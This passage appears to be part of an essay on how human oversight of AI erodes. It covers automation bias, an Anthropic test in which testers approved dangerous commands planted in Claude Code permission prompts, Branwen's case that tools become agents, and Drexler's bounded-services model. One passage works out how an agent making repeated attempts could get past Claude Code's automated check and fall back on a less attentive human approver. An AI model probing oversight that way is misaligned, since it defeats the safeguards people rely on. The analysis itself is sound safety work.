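Wrong advice misleads experts too, though less than novices. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites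 a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, which weakens human review where a very capable system would be most useful.

### Approving commands all day

A person who approves many small actions may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which used to ask permission before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

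An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. But the company's data from real use also suggest habitual approval. Users accept 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. The 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not assigned to these modes at random, so other differences between the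 groups may explain part of the gap.

Like a human reviewer, the automated check is vulnerable to repeated attempts. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If its errors were independent, an agent that tried 20 different dangerous commands would get at least one through 90% of the time. The chance is 30% for three attempts, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. A person then makes the next decision and, according to Anthropic's own figures, is much less likely to catch the danger.

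### Why tools become agents

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Gwern Branwen's earlier essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a general reason to expect such changes, arguing that agents will replace tools because they are more profitable and more capable.

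The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. As a program gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time, so removing it speeds up the job by a larger factor. Suppose a program takes 50 minutes to prepare a report and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the approval would save a sixth of the time. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes ten and a half minutes, and removing the approval makes it 21 times faster.

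The person may also stop adding anything. In chess contests that paired people with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the software suggested. According to Branwen, from about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games. People who rarely decide for themselves lose the skill they need to check the machine, as drivers do when they always follow satellite navigation.

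A company can also replace a predictor with an agent when no human has to approve the outputs. YouTube once chose recommendations by predicting which video a user would watch next, then switched to a reinforcement learning method that accounts for the later effects of each recommendation. Its lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". The earlier predictor's training had not directly rewarded changing users' state.

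Branwen doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example, is just a tool. Drivers act on its routes, their journeys change the traffic, and their phones report the new conditions. Branwen assumes that Google also keeps testing versions of the product to increase its use. If so, Google is running an outer loop that rewards influence on drivers, even if the route planner inside it is as goalless as Karnofsky said.

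The other half of the argument is that choosing makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a program has to find the lowest of 1,000 possible temperatures at which an alloy fails. If it can choose each test, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. If it has to learn from temperatures that someone else picked at random, it will need about a thousand. A network can likewise save computing time by working longer on hard inputs than on easy ones. Acting also makes a system more capable. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

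Branwen adds a short proof. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It doesn't cover safety or cost, which are the usual reasons for choosing a tool.

This half of the argument covers several kinds of choice, most of which do not make a system an agent in the sense that matters for safety. A network that spends more computation on a blurred photograph isn't choosing its answer for the effect that answer will have on the world, and neither is a program that selects the most informative examples from a fixed archive. The safety claim is at risk when a system runs its own experiments or learns from how users respond. Even then, people can run the experiments a predictor proposes, though this adds the delay described in Branwen's economic argument.

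### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler expects most of the value of advanced AI to come from services with limited tasks, such as translating a document or designing an engine. In this model, a collection of services becomes general because it includes the service of developing new ones. No single system needs broad goals or the ability to improve itself. Drexler concludes that a general, self-directed agent would offer "no compelling value", since buyers could get the same results from services that engineers can test, compare and replace.

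Human oversight is part of the product in this model. An engineer who designs a bridge for a town has to find out what the town wants, and removing the town's representatives would make the design worse, even if it saved time. Drexler also distinguishes taking part in a process from setting its aims and monitoring it. Approving every step slows the work down, but a person can set the aims or watch for trouble without holding up each step.

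Speed matters most in what Drexler calls tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or placing a trade, and competition will favour handing control of these to machines. Strategic decisions usually allow time for thought. A machine that can make an excellent strategic decision can also offer several excellent options, so Drexler expects senior people to keep the choice for themselves. If they are short of time, they can choose quickly from those options.

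Drexler does not claim that such services would be safe by default. If developers compete for demand, users may choose the most appealing advice even when it is harmful, much as false news can attract the most readers. Services that feed into one another might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

The forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the 2019 report overlooked foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had left readers picturing a separate model trained from scratch for each task. In a follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler agreed that a single general technology now provides many of the services. He also conceded that general agents seem easier to build than the report had suggested, and that people will probably build them. But foundation models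 support one of his points against Branwen, since they acquired broad knowledge from text with little or no learning through action.

### What companies had deployed by late 2026

The commercial move from tools to agents has largely gone as Branwen expected. Companies now offer personal agents that send email and make purchases. Anthropic says that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, though those customers may have been more productive anyway. Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure toward agents to continue, because any task that still needs a person becomes a bottleneck once machines do the work around it.

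These products also fit much of Drexler's model. People buy them to do particular jobs, such as booking a trip or fixing a program, and Drexler always counted agents with limited tasks among the services. Their success doesn't show that an agent with open-ended goals would be worth more. But an agent that can send email and spend money has a much less definite task than a translator, so the limits on these services are already loosening.

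Drexler may be right about the value of bounded services, but that doesn't support the claim that a tool is safe because a person decides whether to act. An agent that buys a train ticket has a bounded task, but it can spend the money before anyone has looked at the ticket. Safety then depends on the limits of the task and of the accounts the agent can use.

Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions has held up better, at least in programming. Claude Code's users approve nearly every command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent run without approval for all of his own coding, but goes back to checking its work when it reviews other people's code for him. People seem to be delegating the decisions they made badly while still making the ones they care about.

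Users may often reject plans only because they know what they want, and they could still like a harmful one. Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command that a careful reader could recognise from a single line. A dangerous plan might look like Armstrong's list of small errands, with a summary that leaves out the important one. The experiment did not test whether people would catch such a plan.
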